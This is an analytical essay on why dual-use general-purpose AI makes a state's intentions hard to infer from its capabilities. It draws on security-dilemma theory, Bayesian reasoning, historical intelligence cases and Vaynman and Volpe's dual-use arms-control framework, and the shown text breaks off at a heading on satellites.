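# Why dual-use general-purpose AI makes a state's intent hard to read from its capabilities

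## What does it mean to read a state's intent from its capabilities?

Governments cannot see each other's intentions, so they often infer what a rival means to do from what it is able to do. They have long done this with weapons. Artificial intelligence complicates the inference because it is dual-use, meaning that it has both civilian and military applications. The same AI system can be used by a bank, a laboratory or an army, and a state that builds AI for any of these builds much the same things. How much can an observer learn about a state's purpose by watching its dual-use capabilities grow?

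One example is an AI data centre being built in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab*, an entry in the research group's public directory of AI data centres, tracks the site by satellite from the clearing of the land in March 2024. One building was running by July 2025 and four by December. The site now has power for an estimated 221 megawatts of computing equipment, and Epoch AI expects 700 megawatts by the third quarter of 2027, at a total cost of about $26.5 billion.

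An analyst in Washington can trust the site's rough size. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* explains that the chillers needed to keep so many chips from overheating are hard to hide, and Epoch AI judges that about four in five of its power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure. For this site, that would mean between about 160 and 310 megawatts. The site's purpose is much harder to determine. The entry names ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, as owner and user of the chips, but marks both as speculative. VNET, the operator, has described the campus as oriented to large language models and their training, which would fit an army's language models as well as a shopping app's.

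An analyst in Beijing has the same trouble with a site in Memphis, Tennessee. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, the site has a capacity of 946 megawatts, more than four times as large, and this time the owner and users are public. SpaceXAI owns the chips, and Anthropic, Cursor and SpaceXAI use them. All three are commercial firms, but it is still unclear which of their customers, military or civilian, the models will serve. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* observes that governments increasingly treat AI as both a source of growth and a military asset, which gives both analysts reason to look.

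A general-purpose model is an AI model that can perform many kinds of task and that a developer can cheaply adapt to new ones. The most capable are called frontier models. Compute means the chips and data centres on which models are trained and run. In training, a model learns general patterns from vast datasets, for instance by predicting the next word in a sentence (Hickey 2024, *The GPT Dilemma*). Fine-tuning then adapts the model using a smaller, more concentrated dataset. In Hickey's example, a model with a general ability to recognise objects could be fine-tuned on satellite and sensor data to spot the movements of an adversary's missiles. Inference is running the finished model for users. Epoch AI notes that a single data centre may be used for experiments, training and deployment, and the building looks the same from above in each case.

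### The security dilemma

*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) gives the standard account of why such a building might worry a rival. It starts from anarchy, which here means only that no authority stands above states to make and enforce rules between them. Jervis borrows Rousseau's stag hunt, in which hunters who all want the same outcome may still fail to reach it. If they work together, they catch a stag and eat well, but each knows that another may run off after a rabbit and leave the rest with nothing. A hunter who suspects this has reason to run first.

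The security dilemma makes intent even harder to read, because what one state does to protect itself makes others less secure. A householder can put bars on the windows without threatening the neighbours, but states seldom have such a purely defensive option. Britain needed a navy to keep its shipping lanes open, and a navy big enough to do that could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their trade. Before the First World War, British ministers saw clearly what Germany's new fleet could do to Britain. As Jervis points out, they often overlooked that Germany's colonies and trade were already vulnerable to the British navy.

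This can easily lead to a spiral, in which states that want only security arm against each other and grow more hostile. Jervis traces it to a failure of empathy. A government that is sure of its own peaceful aims assumes that its rival is sure of them too, so it concludes that a rival that objects or arms in reply must have had hostile plans. Jervis cites a 1949 Senate hearing on the NATO treaty, where Secretary of State Dean Acheson agreed that no nation had cause to fear the treaty unless it was contemplating aggression. Senator Tom Connally compared the treaty to a law against burglary. By that reasoning, if the Soviet Union felt threatened by the treaty, it must have been contemplating aggression.

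The right response therefore depends on which kind of state one is facing. A security-seeking state wants only to be safe, while an expansionist state would use force to gain more than safety. Mistaking a security-seeking state for an expansionist one worsens the spiral. The opposite mistake is no less dangerous. In the 1930s Britain, anxious not to repeat 1914, treated Hitler as a man with limited grievances.

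Labels for a state's motives can be ambiguous. *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (Glaser, 1997) uses "greedy" rather than "expansionist" because a state may also expand out of fear. By Jervis's account, Revolutionary France went on the offensive in 1799 mainly to protect what it already held, though this made it no less of a threat to the countries it attacked. Motives can also change as new leaders come to power and values shift, and no government can bind its successors. Even a correct reading of a rival can therefore become outdated, and nobody knows when that will happen.

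### Attack, defence and four situations

According to Jervis, the strength of the dilemma depends on two things. The first is whether attack or defence has the advantage, meaning whether it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its land than to defend one's own. He also puts this in terms of money, asking whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar on defence to offset each dollar a rival spends on forces for attack. The second is whether an observer can tell the means of attack from the means of defence. A line of forts can't be used to invade, but mobile heavy guns, which are especially useful for breaking forts, suggest an intent to attack. Combining these two factors gives four possible situations.

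| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Attack and defence look alike** | Doubly dangerous. Security-seeking states buy the same arms as expansionist ones and have reason to strike first. | The dilemma persists in a milder form. States can often meet their security needs without gravely endangering each other. |
| **Attack and defence look different** | No dilemma, but aggression is possible. Security-seeking states can arm differently from expansionist ones, and an attacker's preparations give warning. | Doubly stable. Security-seeking states have no reason to buy offensive arms, and expansionist states reveal themselves if they do. |

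Jervis thinks that most of history belongs in the top right box. Europe before 1914 came close to the top left, largely because statesmen believed in the quick offensive, a belief that trenches and machine guns later proved wrong. He argues that if they had understood their weapons, they would have been in the bottom right. Observers' beliefs about what they can infer from weapons therefore matter as much as what the technology would allow them to infer.

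The ability to tell attack from defence matters more here than whether defence has the advantage. In Jervis's view, a defensive advantage only eases the security dilemma, while a visible difference between offensive and defensive postures nearly eliminates it. Peaceful states could then recognise one another, and an attacker would have to build recognisably offensive weapons before using them.

Many people have doubted that there is a real distinction between offensive and defensive weapons. At the disarmament talks between the wars, the Spanish delegate Salvador de Madariaga said, roughly, that it depended on which end of the weapon one was looking at. The British Foreign Secretary, Sir John Simon, replied that practical people could still see that some cases were clearly on one side, even without a fine line. Simon seems to be right, but only up to a point, because owning a weapon that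 everyone calls offensive does not prove that a state is expansionist. Germany used tanks to break through the Ardennes in 1940, but a properly concentrated French reserve of tanks would have been the best means of cutting them off. Security-seeking states also have their own reasons to buy offensive arms, such as a promise to defend an ally or the need to retake ground lost in the opening weeks of a war.

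### Civilian or military comes first

Jervis writes that states pay special attention to acts for which a peaceful state would have no motive. For example, a new transport link alarms them more when it has no commercial value, because then only military reasons can explain it. By the same reasoning, a facility with obvious and great commercial value, such as a data centre for language models, should alarm other states much less, whatever its builder intends.

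Hickey, who wrote his paper at OpenAI, considers how a state should interpret another state's computing resources. It hardly makes sense to call them offensive or defensive, because those words fit forces and weapons, not a dataset or a warehouse of chips. An observer has to establish whether a capability serves civilian or military ends before asking whether the military ends are offensive. That first step depends on distinguishability, a term Hickey takes from Vaynman and Volpe's work on dual-use technology, which means how easily an observer can tell the military application from the civilian one.

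Hickey also holds that the line between civilian and military is the easier of the two to draw. That is surely true for some things, but his own ratings of distinguishability range from high for the military hardware a model may go into, to low to medium for compute, to very low for algorithms. He expects the line to blur further as models become more general. A capability that is civilian now may also not stay civilian for long. Conversion to military use can be quick and cheap where it takes only fine-tuning, and the quicker it is, the less warning an observer gets.

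Reading intent from an AI build-out therefore takes two inferences, which fail for different reasons. The first is from capability to military use, meaning that armed forces or intelligence services employ the system. The second is from military use to hostile intent, meaning a plan or readiness to use the capability to attack or coerce another state. A battleship's military use was obvious, so the dispute over the Kaiser's fleet was entirely about what he intended to do with it.

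At Ulanqab, the analyst in Washington does not know whether the Chinese army runs models there. If a leak confirmed that it did, the analyst still could not tell from that alone whether China intended to attack. The military uses that Hickey lists include predictive maintenance, intelligence, planning and support for cyber operations. An army wants well-maintained aircraft and good intelligence about its neighbours whether it plans to invade them or stay within its own borders.

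These two uncertainties are often confused with a third, which is doubt about the capability itself. Meserole (2018), who was early in applying the dilemma to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and the Security Dilemma*, worried that nobody knew how armies would use AI on the battlefield or how powerful it would become. This doubt makes the dilemma worse, but it has since eased in some respects because anyone can test commercial models. Meserole himself counted markets as a source of information about what AI can do. Even so, a state could measure a rival's models exactly and still not know what they were for.

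### What "unreadable" means

Hardly any sign is completely unreadable, so the word needs a tighter meaning. Bayes' rule, the rule of probability for revising an estimate in the light of new evidence, supplies one:

odds of hostility after seeing the sign = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio of a sign is the probability that a hostile state would show it, divided by the probability that a state without hostile intent would. If the ratio is 1, seeing the sign gives an observer no reason to change their estimate of the state's intent.

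In a hypothetical example, an observer starts with a 30% probability that a rival is hostile. The rival then openly begins a civilian AI build-out worth billions of dollars. Hostile states would do this with probability 0.95, since they want the capability, and other states with probability 0.90, since they want the money. The observer's new estimate is 0.30 × 0.95 divided by (0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.90), or about 31%, an increase of only one percentage point. If the observer instead saw a sign that hostile states show with probability 0.6 and others with probability 0.1, the estimate would rise from 30% to about 72%.

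Weak signs add up, but slowly. It would take about 33 independent signs as weak as the build-out to equal that one strong sign, and they would not be independent, because the market that explains the first data centre mostly explains the next one too. An observer therefore ends up believing nearly what they believed at the start. Two analysts who began at 10% and 60% would look at the same build-out and come away at about 10% and 61%, each perhaps feeling that it confirmed their view.

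Jervis noticed that states which cannot infer a rival's motives from its forces tend to assume the worst. Glaser calls this judgment logically flawed. Without new information the estimate should not change, and assuming the worst can support needlessly provocative policies. That seems right about belief. A government may still decide to be cautious at 31%, because being wrong could do it so much harm, but that harm bears on whether to race or hold back and does not justify raising the estimate to 90%.

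The weak point in this reasoning is the source of the probabilities. There is no record of past hostile states and their AI data centres from which to count frequencies, so 0.95 and 0.90 can only be judgments. But the arithmetic shows which judgment matters. An analyst who treats a build-out as evidence of hostile intent has to explain why a state without that intent would have been much less likely to build it. The size of the build-out is not an explanation if the commercial demand is there.

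### Three tests for any sign

A sign is evidence of hostile intent to the extent that hostile states show it more often than other states do. This is the likelihood ratio again, and the Ulanqab campus is weak evidence by this measure. An analyst has to assess the ratio separately for each of the two inferences, because a sign such as a contract with an air force may be excellent evidence of military use but poor evidence of hostile intent.

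A sign's likelihood ratio also depends on how hard the sign is to hide or fake. Once a hostile state knows what its rivals are watching for, it will suppress the sign if that is easy, or imitate what a peaceful state would show. This explains the interest in costly signals, which are acts that a hostile state would find too expensive or too risky to imitate. The size of a data centre is very hard to hide, so outsiders know a lot about it, but it is much easier to hide what the chips inside are computing.

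The last test is whether the sign appears before the capability is usable. Jervis could count on warning because an attacker must first develop and deploy offensive weapons, which almost always takes a fair amount of time and is hard to disguise. The building at Ulanqab passes this test because satellite images showed the land being cleared about fifteen months before the first hall began operating. But if its owner, or its owner's government, later fine-tuned one of the models there for targeting, the building would look the same in satellite images.

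## Have states been able to read each other's intentions?

AI can only have made intent harder to read if governments could read it to some extent before. If they never could, the analyst looking at Ulanqab is no worse off than a British minister looking at a German shipyard in 1909. Scholars of international relations have argued for decades about whether states can read each other's intentions, and much of the disagreement is about how sure a government has to be before it can act on its reading.

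### Rosato's case for pessimism

Sebastian Rosato, a political scientist at the University of Notre Dame, thinks that great powers cannot be confident about each other's intentions, by which he means their plans for threatening or using force over the medium to long term. In *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers* (2014), he held that neither a state's domestic character nor its behaviour gives rivals a reliable basis for judging those intentions. He set out the argument step by step in a 2015 International Security policy brief, *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course*.

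He argues first that only a few people know a state's plans for using force against a major rival, and that these people want to keep the plans secret and can lie if pressed. This is as true of the United States as of any other state. Observers therefore have to rely on indirect signs.

Some of those signs come from inside the state. One is the state's goals, on the theory that states seeking security are peaceful and states seeking dominance are not. Rosato points out that historians, even with access to the archives, still disagree about which of these Imperial Germany and the Soviet Union wanted. A state that wants only security may also plan to get it by eliminating a rival. Rosato does not think a shared ideology creates trust either. Germany fought Britain, France, Italy and the United States in the First World War, and he counts all five as liberal powers. He also doubts that voters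 hold democratic leaders back, because those leaders know more about foreign affairs than the public and can use that advantage to get the policy they want.

The point about goals is good, but the other two are weaker. Many historians would deny that the Kaiser's Germany was liberal, and if it wasn't, the war did not test whether liberal states trust each other. The International Security brief also asserts that democracies are no more peaceful than other states. That may be so, but the better-known claim is that democracies rarely fight one another, which could be true even if they fought everyone else as often as dictatorships do.

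Rosato then turns to what states do abroad. A state could cut its arsenal to show that it means no harm, but cuts leave it exposed and may look like weakness, so great powers seldom make them. It could buy mainly defensive weapons, but delegates to the 1932 disarmament conference could not agree on which weapons those were, and a great power has too many missions to do without offensive weapons. It could also join an institution that forbids aggression. Rosato argues that the Concert of Europe, the League of Nations and the United Nations neither explicitly required members to renounce force nor allowed penalties for breaking the rules. That overstates the case, since the UN Charter does tell members to refrain from the threat or use of force. But the five permanent members of the Security Council can veto any measure against themselves, so a great power risks little by signing.

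He gives slightly more weight to a state's past behaviour, which may be informative if the same leader, with the same goals, faces the same conditions at home and abroad. But he thinks politics changes too often for this to help much. States also have reasons to mislead each other. A state planning an attack may act peacefully to lull its victim, while a peaceful one may act tough to deter attackers. Both kinds of deception push a sign's likelihood ratio towards 1.

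Future intentions are even harder to read. Rosato argues that a state may rethink its plans because of a change of leaders, shifts in power, new alliances or new technology, yet its rivals have to decide now which forces they will have in ten years. He concludes that intense competition between the United States and China is virtually inevitable if China continues to rise.

### The replies

A year later, *Correspondence* (Glaser, Kydd, Haas and Owen, 2015) challenged Rosato in the same journal. All four writers had done work that would be weakened if Rosato were right.

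Charles Glaser does not think that uncertainty by itself favours arming. Arming against a peaceful rival starts a spiral of mutual arming, so a very unsure state may run less risk by cooperating in the hope that the rival does too. Even if all of Rosato's evidence is correct, it does not answer this argument. He shows that states cannot be confident of each other's intentions, but he allows that signs may reduce their uncertainty a little. Whether that is enough to justify cooperating depends on how much harm would follow from trusting a hostile rival and from arming against a peaceful one.

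Andrew Kydd believes that peaceful states can show that they are peaceful. In his model, peaceful and hostile states lose equally if they cooperate and the other side takes advantage of them, but a hostile state that cooperates also gives up the chance to take advantage itself. A peaceful state is therefore always somewhat more willing to cooperate, so at some level of stakes it will take the risk and a hostile state will not. Yoder and Haynes later tested the model on human subjects in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (2020).

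Pessimists answer that these conditions rarely arise, because when states are afraid, any gesture big enough to convince the other side is too dangerous to make. Kydd would reply that states can start with smaller gestures, since his result holds at any level of trust as long as the first stakes are smaller when trust is lower. The mathematics seems right, but it requires the two sides to agree roughly on how big the stakes are and to see clearly what the other did, and real governments often can't count on either.

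Haas and Owen put more weight on a state's domestic political system. Owen has argued that liberal states trust the states they recognise as liberal. In *In the Eye of the Beholder*, Yarhi-Milo (2013) quotes a finding from Haas's study of the end of the Cold War that most American leaders believed in Mikhail Gorbachev's liberalism only after he proposed major democratic institutions. Greater tolerance and respect for human rights had not been enough to convince them. Competitive elections are good evidence of liberalism because a leader who meant to rule unchecked would have a lot to lose by faking them. But great powers rarely remake their political systems, so observers can seldom use this sign.

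Rosato replied in the same exchange and later examined historical cases in his book *Intentions in Great Power Politics* (2021). The cases are pairs of states that supposedly trusted each other, including Britain and the United States during their rapprochement and the two superpowers at the end of the Cold War. He argues that even these pairs mistrusted each other and struggled for advantage. But mistrust comes in degrees, and Washington could keep hedging against Moscow in 1988 while thinking it much less dangerous than it had been five years before.

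### What leaders and intelligence services relied on

Keren Yarhi-Milo studied what evidence three governments used to judge their adversaries' intentions. She reviewed more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports and interviewed former officials. Theorists had expected observers to look at an adversary's military strength or at its costly actions, such as withdrawing from a war. Her own explanation, which she calls selective attention, is that leaders trust whatever fits their expectations or makes a vivid impression, while intelligence services rely on what they are best at measuring, usually weapons.

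She did not rate anyone's accuracy, because that would require establishing what Hitler or the Soviet leaders really believed about their own plans. But her account gives dates, which allows a rough comparison with later events.

| Observer | Main evidence | Judgment | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robert Vansittart, British Foreign Office, 1934 | Hitler's writings, German speeches and past German conduct | Hitler was determined to revise the order in Eastern Europe, and soon | Germany took Austria and the Sudetenland in 1938 |
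| Neville Chamberlain, British prime minister, 1938 | Meetings with Hitler and his private assurances | Hitler wanted to unite Germans and would keep his word | German troops occupied Prague in March 1939 |
| British Chiefs of Staff, April 1938 | Size and readiness of the German army | Germany would not be ready for war before January 1942 | War began in September 1939 |
| Zbigniew Brzezinski, US national security adviser, 1978–79 | Soviet interventions in Africa | Moscow had an expansionist grand design | The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, for reasons still in dispute |
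| Cyrus Vance, US secretary of state, 1978–80 | The same interventions, and then Afghanistan | Moscow was exploiting opportunities | As above |
| Ronald Reagan, US president, 1987–88 | Summits with Gorbachev, an arms treaty and the withdrawal from Afghanistan | Soviet aims had changed | Eastern Europe's communist governments fell in 1989 without Soviet intervention |
| US intelligence agencies, 1987–88 | Soviet forces and the balance of power | Gorbachev's concessions were tactical | The agencies revised their view in mid-1989 |

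Counting weapons had some value. In late 1937 the British Chiefs of Staff thought a German land offensive unlikely before 1939 or 1940, which was about right. But they wrongly assumed that Hitler would wait until his army met their own standard of readiness, and by April 1938 they had moved the expected date to 1942.

American agencies made a similar assumption about Moscow, predicting in a 1980 estimate that Soviet foreign policy would grow more aggressive as the Soviet military advantage grew. In 1988 they believed that Soviet forces were still getting stronger, yet the Soviet army was leaving Afghanistan. They considered Gorbachev's arms proposals a ploy, and in an estimate issued five days after the Berlin Wall fell, they still warned of a possible unprovoked attack on Western Europe.

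Their method was also partly circular, because the agencies used assumptions about Soviet intentions to estimate Soviet forces and then treated the estimates as evidence of those intentions. As Yarhi-Milo notes, they overestimated Soviet forces in the 1980s, and partly for that reason overstated Soviet hostility. George Tenet, who later ran the CIA, admitted that intelligence is better at "counting heads than divining what is going on inside them".

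The political leaders mostly did not infer intent from the counts. In one report to President Jimmy Carter, Brzezinski wrote that Soviet defence programmes went beyond what was needed for deterrence, but that he did not know why. The difference between offensive and defensive weapons, in which Jervis placed much hope, also had little influence on the leaders.

Leaders often did trust their own impressions of the other side. Chamberlain wrote to his sister in September 1938 that he had seen hardness and ruthlessness in Hitler's face, but also a man who would keep his word. Reagan came to call Gorbachev a friend. Hitler and Gorbachev both made a good impression, yet Chamberlain was badly wrong and Reagan was largely right, so a good personal impression is weak evidence of intent.

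Reagan also had better evidence than Chamberlain. Gorbachev accepted unequal cuts in medium-range missiles, pulled troops out of Afghanistan and proposed competitive elections with secret ballots. In September 1987 his foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, privately told the American secretary of state, George Shultz, that the troops would leave Afghanistan within a year, and the withdrawal began the next spring. Chamberlain's impression of Hitler contradicted Hitler's record of broken promises, as some of Chamberlain's own ministers could see.

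Costly actions were therefore the better guide, but officials with different expectations drew different lessons from them. Brzezinski saw Moscow's actions in Ethiopia as part of a grand design. Vance thought Moscow had merely taken an opportunity, and he did not change his mind after the invasion of Afghanistan. Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's secretary of defence, thought Moscow still had aggressive designs despite the missile treaty and the withdrawal from Afghanistan. A strong sign of intent should change the views even of observers who start from different estimates, but these actions hardly changed Vance's or Weinberger's.

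Evidence of hostility also tended to persuade people too late. Nevile Henderson, the British ambassador in Berlin, wrote in July 1937 that he would doubt that Germany had aggressive intentions towards Britain unless it went back on its 1935 naval agreement. Naming a test in advance was sensible, but Hitler renounced the agreement only in April 1939, six weeks after his troops entered Prague. Carter, too, decided that the Soviet Union was expansionist only after it invaded Afghanistan. Vansittart did much better by taking seriously what the Nazis said and wrote, though even he at first thought their aims were limited.

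Three famous cases are not enough to estimate how often states read each other's intentions correctly. All three involve a Western democracy judging a dictatorship, because the dictatorships' records are too thin to study their judgments in the same way. The cases therefore offer little help in guessing how Beijing reads Washington's intentions.

### Experiments on trust

Experiments can separate influences that are hard to tell apart in archival records. Yoder and Haynes had 321 people, nearly all undergraduates, play a two-round game based on Kydd's model at a Purdue University laboratory. They collected 8,046 observations over 18 sessions. Software paired the players at random and assigned each one a type, either benign or hostile. Players knew their own type but only the probability that the other player was benign, which was one third, one half or two thirds.

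In the second round, each player chose whether to cooperate or defect, with these payoffs:

| Player's type | Both cooperate | Player cooperates, other defects | Player defects, other cooperates | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | $1.00 | $0 | $0.67 | $0.33 |
| Hostile | $0.67 | $0 | $1.00 | $0.33 |

The first round's payoffs were the second round's multiplied by a factor between 0.2 and 2, so the first round could be a small test of trust or a bigger gamble than the second. Between rounds, each player saw what the other had done and earned 50 cents for correctly guessing the other's type.

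A hostile player always does better by defecting in the second round. A benign player's best choice depends on the probability *p* that the other player will cooperate. Cooperating earns *p* dollars on average and defecting earns about (1 + *p*)/3, so cooperating earns more once *p* is above one half. In this game at least, a benign player needs only slightly better than even odds that the other will cooperate, far less than the confidence Rosato says states lack.

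Kydd's mechanism worked in the direction he predicted. Benign players made just under 60% of the cooperative moves when the first round was worth a fifth of the second, and nearly 85% when it was worth twice as much as the second. If about half of all the players were benign, these shares imply that benign players were roughly 1.5 times as likely to cooperate as the others in the first case, and nearly 6 times as likely in the second. Players' trust also rose more when the other player's cooperation had been riskier.

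Even so, cooperation was much rarer than the model predicts. In 14 of the 18 combinations of trust and stakes tested, two benign players should always have cooperated in the second round. Averaged over all levels of trust, the cooperation rate never rose much above 40%, and it peaked at 54% when trust was high. When trust was low, between 60% and 80% of benign pairs failed to cooperate even at middling stakes, where the model predicts reassurance will work best.

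Excessive suspicion explains part of the shortfall. Benign players defected 43.4% of the time when a rational benign player would have cooperated in the first round. Yoder and Haynes compared these defectors with benign players who had cooperated, in situations where an honest signal should have worked. After seeing the other player cooperate, the defectors raised their trust by about 19 percentage points and the cooperators by about 25. The defectors guessed the other player's type correctly 65% of the time, compared with 79% for the cooperators. Yoder and Haynes infer that some people are disposed to assume the worst, and that anarchy does not force rational states to do so.

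The players were students, and Yoder and Haynes accept that experienced officials might come closer to the model's predictions. A more serious limitation is that the game removes much of what makes intentions hard to read. Players could see whether the other had cooperated, while Carter's advisers could not agree on what an invasion meant. Each player also had a fixed type, and both players knew the odds. The experiment therefore shows that many people distrust a clear signal even when their distrust costs them money, but not how often real states manage to send one.

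Governments also decide in groups, which may make matters worse. In a large experiment that Kertzer describes, groups started with significantly higher estimates of an adversary's resolve than individuals did, and then changed them less when they received new information. Resolve, meaning willingness to fight, differs from hostility. But if groups also revise their estimates of hostility less, a cabinet would be harder to reassure than an individual.

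Jervis blamed the spiral on a failure of empathy, which suggests asking each side to imagine the other's point of view. Kai Quek, Ryan Brutger and Joshua Kertzer tested this on Chinese and American respondents in *Perspective Taking and Security Dilemma Thinking* (2024). They found that the effect depended on what respondents already believed, so the exercise was not a dependable remedy. Someone who is sure that the other side is hostile may just imagine that hostility more vividly. Abbe (2026), in a monograph on how Americans and Chinese perceive each other, also sees risks in treating perspective-taking as a cure for misperception.

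Such surveys can show whether ordinary people in two rival countries reason in ways that would contribute to a spiral. This matters because leaders come from those publics and have to keep some of their support. But respondents have no secret intelligence, have never met the rival leader and will not have to answer for a mistake. Yarhi-Milo's cases suggest that such a meeting can change a president's mind, for better or worse.

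### Intentions that do not exist yet

A government may have no settled plan for a capability. It may build one for trade or prestige, or because a rival has one, and find out only later what else it could do with it. The scholars and experimenters mostly treat intent instead as something a state already has and either hides or reveals.

Yarhi-Milo's category of the opportunistic state comes close to this. Such a state wants more power but does not actively seek it, and acts only when it expects to lose little by it. Vance thought the Soviet Union was behaving this way in Africa. If he was right, a spy who had read every file in Moscow a few years earlier might have found no plan to send forces to Ethiopia, because nobody there had thought of it yet.

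If a state's aims grow with its means, then a rival's growing strength is evidence about what it will want later, even if it wants nothing alarming now. Analysts who judge a state's intentions by counting its weapons therefore have a better argument than their record suggests. Aims do not always follow means, though. Hitler published his aims before he had an army to pursue them with.

An estimate of a rival's current intentions is useful even though Rosato is right that intentions change. Suppose an observer puts the probability that a rival is hostile at 10%, and the rival has a 5% chance each year of rethinking its plans. The chance that today's plan survives for ten years is 0.95^10, or about 60%. If a new plan would be hostile 30% of the time, the probability of hostility in ten years is 0.60 × 0.10 + 0.40 × 0.30, or about 18%. The estimate has become less informative, but the observer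 still knows more than if they had started from 30%. If the rival rethought its plans every year or two, today's estimate would be almost no help in predicting its intentions a decade from now.

When a state has a capability before it has any plan to use it, observers have to ask what its current government, or a later one, would do with it. American intelligence analysts tried to answer a similar question in 1978, when they considered who might succeed Leonid Brezhnev. They judged that new leaders who were more impressed by Soviet military strength might use force more assertively. Gorbachev took power seven years later. Nobody could have read his intention to leave Afghanistan in 1978, because the Soviet Union had not yet invaded it.

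## Which earlier dual-use technologies could be told apart, and why?

American officials had to work out whether a new Soviet rocket was a missile or a space launcher before they could ask what the Soviet Union meant to do with it. In 1962 they often couldn't tell, but by 1971 they could, even though the two kinds of rocket still worked on the same principles. How hard it is to infer military use from a capability can therefore change, and it helps to know what that depends on before asking where AI fits.

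*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) compares rockets with 23 other technologies to explain why states have agreed to limit some of them and not others. Such arms control agreements usually depend on telling military from civilian use, so the cases also show when observers could do that, though they show much less about hostile intent.

### Distinguishability and integration

Vaynman and Volpe use four attributes to judge how easily a technology's military and civilian versions can be told apart. One is physical properties, such as size, shape and materials. Heavy guns and armour distinguish a battleship from a cargo ship, but some microbes that can be used as weapons also have peaceful uses and are too small to see. Another is the development pathway, or how far the two versions share equipment and production methods. Where they share nearly everything, a state can do most of the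 work on a weapon while claiming a peaceful purpose.

Doctrine and deployment matter too, because armed forces may use a technology differently from civilians and keep it in different places. The last attribute is how quickly a civilian version can be converted to military use. Ordinary railway wagons could not take the recoil of the huge guns that armies mounted on rails in the First World War, and building a new wagon was quicker than converting an old one.

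Distinguishability determines how closely an observer has to look, and integration determines what else the observer would see. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use a technology. Its two attributes are pervasiveness, which is the range and depth of the technology's uses, and marginal cost, which matters because a technology that is cheap to make and deploy tends to spread. Vaynman and Volpe score military and civilian integration separately because the two can differ. For example, navies use submarines for many kinds of mission, but civilians have hardly any uses for them.

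Suppose two states banned armed drones and let inspectors into each other's civilian drone factories. The inspectors would learn where the other state could build all its other military drones in wartime, which would help their own state choose targets. They might also learn trade secrets about power systems. An agreement has to give each side enough information to catch cheating without revealing too much else, and this is harder the more integrated the technology is.

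Combining distinguishability and integration gives four predictions:

| | Niche technology | Highly integrated technology |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Best prospects for agreement. Two episodes: rockets from 1970 and satellites before 1970. | Modest prospects. Inspectors would see too much, but states can often check from outside. Sixteen episodes, including warships, aircraft and artillery. |
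| **Hard to tell apart** | Modest prospects. States need inspectors and can afford to admit them. Six episodes, including nuclear technology, chemical weapons and rockets before 1970. | The "dead zone", where arms control should fail. Five episodes: cyber weapons, motor vehicles, drones from 2006, biotechnology from 1953 and satellites from 1970. |

### Twenty-four technologies, 29 episodes

The dataset aims to include every technology that states have used as a weapon or weapons platform since the industrial revolution. Vaynman and Volpe drew on existing lists of military technologies and checked the result against the text of every arms control agreement from 1816 to 2010. They wrote a case study of each technology, scored it high or low on distinguishability and integration, and then examined what happened when states tried to limit it. Five technologies changed enough to need two entries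 each, so the 24 technologies make up 29 episodes.

Observers could readily tell military from civilian use for 18 of the 29 technologies. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 had no inspectors because intelligence services could see from outside whether a shipyard was building a battleship. Biotechnology is the only technology in the dead zone that produced an arms control agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, which has serious verification problems.

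The theory seems to fit the history well partly because its predictions are loose. "Modest prospects" is compatible with both success and failure. Vaynman and Volpe count the collapse of the 1960s talks on limiting missiles and the success of the talks on nuclear non-proliferation as strong support for the same prediction. They also apply a more specific test to the two mixed groups, checking whether states chose the kind of monitoring the theory expects. But only seven episodes fall in the other two groups, where the theory clearly predicts success or failure. In another five the verdict is neutral, often because something else explains the outcome, such as a victor imposing terms on a defeated country.

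Anyone who scores a historical case as high or low also knows how the talks ended, and that knowledge may bias such a rough judgment. The best protection is evidence from outside the talks, and some exists for the rocket case.

### Rockets became easier to read

Both the Soviet Union and the United States used modified missiles in their early space programmes. The Soviet R-7 became operational as an intercontinental missile in August 1957, and a modified R-7 put Sputnik into orbit that October. The United States launched its early Mercury capsules on modified Atlas missiles. By 1962 American reconnaissance satellites had helped to identify the main Soviet launch facilities, but their locations did not reveal their purpose. In an estimate that December, US intelligence agencies wrote that the Soviet space and missile programmes "used the same boosters and launching facilities", and quoted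 a prominent Soviet scientist as saying that his country made no distinction between military and civilian projects.

In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on American and Soviet missiles and bombers. Each side would have had to declare its factories for space boosters as well as missiles, announce every launch and let observers look at the rocket beforehand. Moscow rejected inspection. Washington might eventually have rejected it too, because its officials privately worried that inspectors would learn too much about American warheads and decided that inspecting such factories was not in the American interest. This fits poorly with the theory of Vaynman and Volpe, who classify long-range rockets as a niche technology and expect states to find inspection of niche technologies tolerable.

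The designs of space launchers and missiles then diverged. Space launchers got bigger to lift heavier payloads. Most still used liquid fuel, which crews loaded at the pad, and they flew from well-known sites after days of preparation, often waiting for good weather. Missiles had to survive an attack and fly at short notice in any weather, so the superpowers moved them into hardened silos and later also onto mobile launchers. In a 1971 estimate, American analysts could easily tell Soviet missiles from space launchers. The United States stopped demanding inspections, and the two agreements from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) relied on each side's own intelligence.

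Some scholars credit better satellites with making it possible to tell the rockets apart. Vaynman and Volpe respond that the 1971 estimate relied on differences between the rockets and between their launch sites, though they grant that these became easier to see as satellites improved. Both the differences and the better satellites were probably needed, since a sharper photograph doesn't help if the two rockets look identical.

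A Soviet launch pad in 1962 was weak evidence of military use, but a silo in 1971 was very strong evidence. The Soviet Union could have hidden missiles among its space launchers, but only by leaving them exposed and slow to launch, which would have made them worse weapons. Even a silo did not show whether a state intended to strike first, because it protects a missile kept for retaliation just as well.

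Recognisable weapons also did not guarantee that the treaties would last. New START, the last binding agreement of this kind between the United States and Russia, expired on 5 February 2026 (Rakotoarimanga, 2026, *Emerging Technology and the Decline of Arms Control Verification*).

### Satellites became harder to read

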